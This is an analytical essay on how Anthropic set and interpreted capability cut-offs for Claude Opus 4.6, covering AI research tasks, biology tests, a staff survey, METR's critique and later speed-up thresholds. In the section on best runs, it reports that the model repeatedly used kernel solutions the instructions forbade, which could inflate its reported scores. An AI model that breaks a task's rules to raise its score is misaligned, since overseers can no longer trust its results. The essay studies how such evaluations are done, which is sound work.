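The table covers six tasks from Anthropic's first suite of AI research tests, its second suite, and a set of software tasks. The hours are Anthropic's estimates of how long a human expert would need to reach the cut-off, or another mark where the table gives one.

| Indicator | Cut-off | Source of the cut-off | Result | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel speed-up | 100× | set by Anthropic; 200× is put at 8 hours and 300× at 40 | best 190× (standard setup), 427× (experimental setup) | 1.9 and 4.3 times the cut-off |
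| Time series, medium version | error of at most 5.8 | human baseline; 8 hours | best 5.76 | passed by 0.04 |
| Time series, hard version | error of at most 5.3 | human baseline | best 5.86 | missed by 0.56 |
| Text-based reinforcement learning | 0.9 | reference solutions; 8 hours | best 0.975 | passed by 0.075 |
| Language model training | 4× | expert's solution; 4 to 8 hours | 34× | 8.5 times the cut-off |
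| Four-legged robot control, two versions | 12 | expert baselines; 4 hours | best 20.96 and 21.99 | passed by 9 and 10 |
| Compiler, basic tests | 90% | set by Anthropic | 98.2% | passed by 8 points |
| Compiler, complex tests | 90% | set by Anthropic; 40 hours | 65.83% | missed by 24 points |
| Research suite 2 | 0.6 | Anthropic's judgement | 0.6124 | passed by 0.0124 |
| Hard software tasks | 22.5 of 45 | half of the tasks | 21.24 | missed by 1.26 |

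In the kernel task, the model has to speed up a kernel, a small program that carries out calculations on a chip. In the text-based task, it writes software that helps a weaker model do better. In the compiler task, it writes a program that translates an unfamiliar programming language. The second suite contains scaled-down versions of research that Anthropic's staff have done.

Several cut-offs are based on an expert's solution, which makes the meaning of a pass clear, but that solution may represent only a few hours of work. On language model training, the unchanged program has a speed-up of 1×, the expert reached 4× and Opus 4.6 reached 34×, which gives the model an anchored fraction of (34 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 11. Anthropic says this task has an extremely high skill ceiling. An expert given a month would presumably have got well past 4×, so a pass is weak evidence about whether the model could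 replace somebody employed for years.

In its summary of the first suite, Anthropic names time series forecasting as the only exception to the passes, but the model also missed the cut-off on the complex compiler tests by a wide margin. On both tasks it passed an easier version and failed a harder one, so Anthropic should have named both as exceptions or neither. Anthropic has since corrected some of the card's other scores, but its changelog up to 6 March 2026 lists no change to this summary.

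### Best runs and typical runs

Anthropic ran each of these automated tests 30 times and usually reported the highest score. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of 30 is on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so this choice can matter a lot.

Claude Opus 4.6 passed three of the tasks whether they are scored by the best run or a typical one. The average run passed on the kernel and text-based tasks, and the median run passed on both versions of the robot task. For language model training, the cut-off applies to the average score, and Anthropic doesn't say whether 34× is an average or a best result. If 34× is the best result, the model would fail only if its average were less than about an eighth of that.

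The medium version of time series forecasting is different because only one run passed, and that pass depends on the number of attempts at least as much as on the model. If the model's chance of success is 1 in 30 on each run, it has a 64% chance of at least one pass in 30 runs and a 16% chance in five runs.

There is a good case for using the best run anyway. A pass here is a warning, and missing a dangerous ability is probably worse than a false alarm. Also, a laboratory that wants a faster kernel can make 30 attempts and keep the fastest, since a computer can measure the speed. This second reason is weaker for research where nobody can easily tell which attempt is right.

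Anthropic also found faults in the testing software, including some in the grading, and argues that they don't change the overall picture because it ran so many trials and mostly reported the maximum. That argument holds for faults that lower a score, but not for faults that raise one. In two parts of a kernel test, Opus 4.6 consistently used solutions that the instructions explicitly forbade, and choosing the highest score could select those runs. Anthropic doesn't give a score that excludes those runs.

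### The setup and the expert hours

The kernel result also depends on the software the model works through. The best speed-up was 190× with Anthropic's standard setup and 427× with an experimental one.

| Kernel cut-off | Estimated expert time | Standard setup (190×) | Experimental setup (427×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100× | between 1 and 8 hours | pass | pass |
| 200× | 8 hours | fail | pass |
| 300× | 40 hours | fail | pass |

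Anthropic chose 100×, the only one of these cut-offs at which the setup makes no difference to whether the model passes. It gives no reason for that number, which doesn't correspond to any of its own time estimates. With a cut-off at a full working day, the model would have narrowly failed in the standard setup but passed in the experimental one, where its result corresponds to more than a week's work.

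Anthropic wanted to know what the model could do with better tools, so the higher figure, 427×, is the relevant one. Anthropic treats it as a sign that current tools, rather than the model, are the constraint. I might ignore the figure if it were a claim about what customers get.

The time estimates also sort the results better than the cut-offs do. The model comfortably passed the two tasks with marks of roughly half a day. On the three eight-hour marks, it clearly passed the text-based task, passed the medium forecasting task once, and just missed 200× on the kernel in the standard setup. Of the two 40-hour marks, it missed the one for the compiler and reached the one for the kernel only with the experimental setup. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that the model could reliably do work that takes a person half a day, but could rarely do work that takes a week. Anthropic's description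 of the tests as mostly "saturated" hides this pattern.

The number of passes also depends on these choices. Of the eight indicators, Opus 4.6 passes seven if the easier versions of the forecasting and compiler tasks count, and five if the harder versions count. Also raising the kernel cut-off to 200× in the standard setup reduces the number from five to four. If failing any one indicator were enough to rule out the ability, it would be ruled out in every case, because the model always fails the software tasks. But that rule makes sense only if a junior researcher must be able to do every task, and many good researchers couldn't write a compiler.

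### Two scores close to the cut-off

Opus 4.6 scored 0.6124 on the second research suite, just above the cut-off of 0.6. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 0.604. Anthropic describes the cut-off as conservative and admits that the line between weak and strong performance is subjective. It doesn't give the number of tasks, so readers can't calculate the sampling error. If there were 20 equally weighted tasks, with scores that had a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error would be 0.067, more than five times the 0.0124 by which Opus 4.6 exceeded the cut-off.

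This uncertainty doesn't weaken the warning, because both models would still pass with a guard band below the cut-off.

On the hard software tasks, a guard band would reverse the result. The model solved 21.24 of 45 tasks on average, or 47.2%, and the cut-off is 50%. If the tasks are a sample of similar work, the 95% interval could run from about 15 to 28 tasks. A guard band of the kind described earlier would lower the limit from 22.5 to about 17, and the model would pass. (The cut-off calls for an average over 10 runs, but ten whole numbers can't average 21.24. An average over 25 runs can, and Anthropic used 25 for its other results on this benchmark.)

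The software tasks test for a lower capability threshold, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours. Anthropic had already met the requirements attached to that threshold, so this result had little practical effect. Still, it is odd that the model failed the test for the lower threshold and passed most of those for the higher one. The scoring probably explains part of this. The software test requires an average success rate of 50% across 45 problems, while most of the research tests require one good run on one problem.

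### Biology tests with and without a pass mark

Anthropic used a wider variety of cut-offs in its biology tests. On a multiple-choice virology test, the cut-off was the experts' average of 22.1%, and Opus 4.6 scored 48.3%. Two longer virology tasks had two cut-offs each. A score below 50% would rule out a lower level of danger, a score above 80% would suggest that the model had reached that level, and a score in between would mean more tests were needed. The model's best score in five runs was 79% on one task and 90% on the other. Anthropic treated 79% as being at the upper cut-off, which is sensible when passing a test is a sign of danger.

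Anthropic said it was unclear what the passing score should be for one set of questions, about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms. Biologists with PhDs had scored 14% on some of the questions, and Opus 4.6 scored 60.3%. Anthropic expects that a model that does badly on this set couldn't help with creative weapons development, but it doesn't know what a good score implies, so it uses the set only as a weak sign of progress.

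That is better than inventing a pass mark. The PhDs' score could still be used as a cut-off in one direction, since a score below 14% would be evidence that a model lacks the ability, but recent models score far above that. Anthropic also worries that when changes are gradual, a model can cross an important threshold unnoticed. Its last three models scored 48.8%, 52.4% and 60.3% on this set, so this could easily happen if each model were compared only with the one before.

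In another test, experts used the model to help write a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Fewer failures indicate a more dangerous model. In earlier rounds, Anthropic treated an average below 4.5 as an important sign of increasing capability. After consulting experts, it lowered the cut-off to 1.8 because it thought this better reflected the obstacles people would meet in a real laboratory.

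The change makes it harder for a model to trigger the warning. It didn't affect the result for Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures, and readers can check this because Anthropic reports both cut-offs. But a future model whose users averaged 3 failures would have triggered the warning under the old cut-off and won't under the new one.

Comparisons between models on this test are harder to trust because each model's users had a different amount of time. Users of Opus 4 had two days and averaged 8.4 failures, users of Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged 6.6, and users of Opus 4.5 had four days and averaged 5.6. Average failures fell as the time increased, as one would expect if only time mattered.

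### A verdict based on 16 employees

Because Opus 4.6 had passed most of the AI research tests, Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out AI R&D-4. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, who said whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the surrounding software.

Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers, because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent. Anthropic reports that each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection, which reduced the final count of worrying answers to 0 of 16.

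Anthropic had set no cut-off for the survey. It says it would broadly expect a model at the threshold to get many positive answers across most or all of the company's fields of work. It is unclear whether five of 16 counts as "many". Even if the staff were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of positive answers would run from 14% to 56% before the follow-up and from 0% to 19% after it. If the cut-off for ruling out the ability were positive answers from fewer than a quarter of staff, the result would be inconclusive before the follow-up, but the ability would be clearly ruled out after it.

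Anthropic relied on its staff because it thought that measuring a model's effect on real research could be more accurate than building another fixed set of tasks, and because the threshold requires sustained competence over long projects, which the existing tests barely cover. In explaining their doubts, the staff said the model lacked taste in finding simple solutions, struggled to revise its plans when it got new information, and lost track of context in large codebases. Anthropic had deliberately included people who weren't heavy users, since heavy users might do work that is unusually easy to automate, but it acknowledged that lighter users know less about the model.

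Anthropic also reduced the harm that a wrong verdict could do. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every frontier model more capable of AI research than Opus 4.5, so that its compliance wouldn't depend on "difficult and subjective assessments". It published the report for Opus 4.6 within days of the model's release. Anthropic thus did much of what a positive verdict would have required without having reached one, which is sensible when a needless report does far less harm than a missed danger.

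In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi agreed with the decision to release the model but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down. That seems about right, because the tests had done what rule-out tests can do and Anthropic had no comparably precise evidence to replace them.

### Why METR rejected the argument and accepted the conclusion

Anthropic used the same survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, where it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence inadequate for that conclusion.

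METR's most damaging criticism is that the lowest probability staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer. If all 16 had put the chance at 45%, the survey would still have recorded no positive answers, even though 45% is not a very low chance. METR recommends adding an option such as "below 1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

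METR also doubts that people can judge these things accurately, partly because of its own experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity. It also raises several smaller problems. Staff were told at the start of the survey that their answers would help to rule the threshold in or out, and a heading above the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Both could have led staff to give lower estimates.

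Contacting only the five people who gave worrying answers could also bias the result. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. But even without pressure, rechecking just the worrying answers can only reduce their number. If Anthropic had also questioned the 11 others, one or two might have become less sure that the model would fall short.

The count of zero was also slightly inaccurate. In its original review, METR (2026) reported that one of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". The correct result was 15 "no" answers and one missing answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the count.

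Another criticism is that the capability threshold itself is about replacing researchers, but AI could greatly speed up AI research without replacing them completely. For example, it could run all the experiments while people choose the direction. Even a perfect survey on whether AI could replace a junior employee would miss that danger.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in key fields, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it doing so. METR writes that without this outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information and might have disagreed with the conclusion.

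Those months of public use are good evidence about the model, but Anthropic didn't have that evidence when it decided to release the model. METR's agreement therefore supports Anthropic's verdict, but it doesn't show that Anthropic reached it by a sound method.

### How Google and OpenAI set theirs

Google's alert thresholds work much like Anthropic's rule-out tests, and both companies rely on judgement once a model passes. Google's approach has the advantage of a recognised result for models that meet the alert threshold but do not reach the critical level, which is what it found for Gemini 3 Pro on cyber attacks. Anthropic could only describe Opus 4.6 as being in a "gray zone".

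OpenAI has based some of its cut-offs on human experts' scores. In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, it tested whether the model could fix faulty laboratory procedures, and used the 80th-percentile score of 12 experts, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. With only 12 experts, the 80th percentile is close to the third-best score, so replacing one or two of them could change the threshold noticeably. This threshold is also less cautious than the experts' average, which Anthropic used for its virology test, because a model must score higher to trigger the warning.

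### From replacing a researcher to doubling the pace

Later in February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In that month's Risk Report, Anthropic changed the question from whether a model could do one entry-level job to whether a model could fully automate the work needed for research in key fields, with AI research as an early indicator. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) records another update to the threshold for automated AI research. By then, much of the discussion was about whether AI had doubled the pace of progress.

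This answers METR's complaint that AI could speed up research without replacing researchers. It also makes the threshold numerical, and Anthropic was soon very close to it. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public version of the August report said that AI was making research significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

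Because the estimate of 1.97 is so uncertain, "undecided" would have been a more accurate description than "not yet". A warning threshold should have a guard band below the cut-off, and with one, this threshold would have counted as met. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

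In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), written with access to internal data, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the factor was 1.9, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

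The factor of 1.9 depends on which models count. Anthropic had earlier published a factor of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released. The factor also depends on the baseline period. METR warns that progress may have been unusually slow before October 2025. If a normal pace would have been 10% faster than the pace measured for that period, the factor would fall from 1.9 to about 1.7. All these values are below 2, but 2 is well within the interval around 1.9.

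Relying on staff opinion would have led to a very different conclusion. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR's criticism is a good reason to be wary of the February survey too, although staff there answered a different question.

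Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

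In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

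The policy allows this, since the threshold applies to an expected speed-up as well as an observed one. That is sensible for a warning, because a developer who waits until the measured factor is clearly above 2 may wait for several more models and so introduce safeguards late. The rule also makes the difference between 1.9 and 1.97 much less important.

An expected speed-up is harder to check than a score. Anthropic could make checking easier by publishing the size of the speed-up it expects, the date it expects to reach it and the measure it will use.
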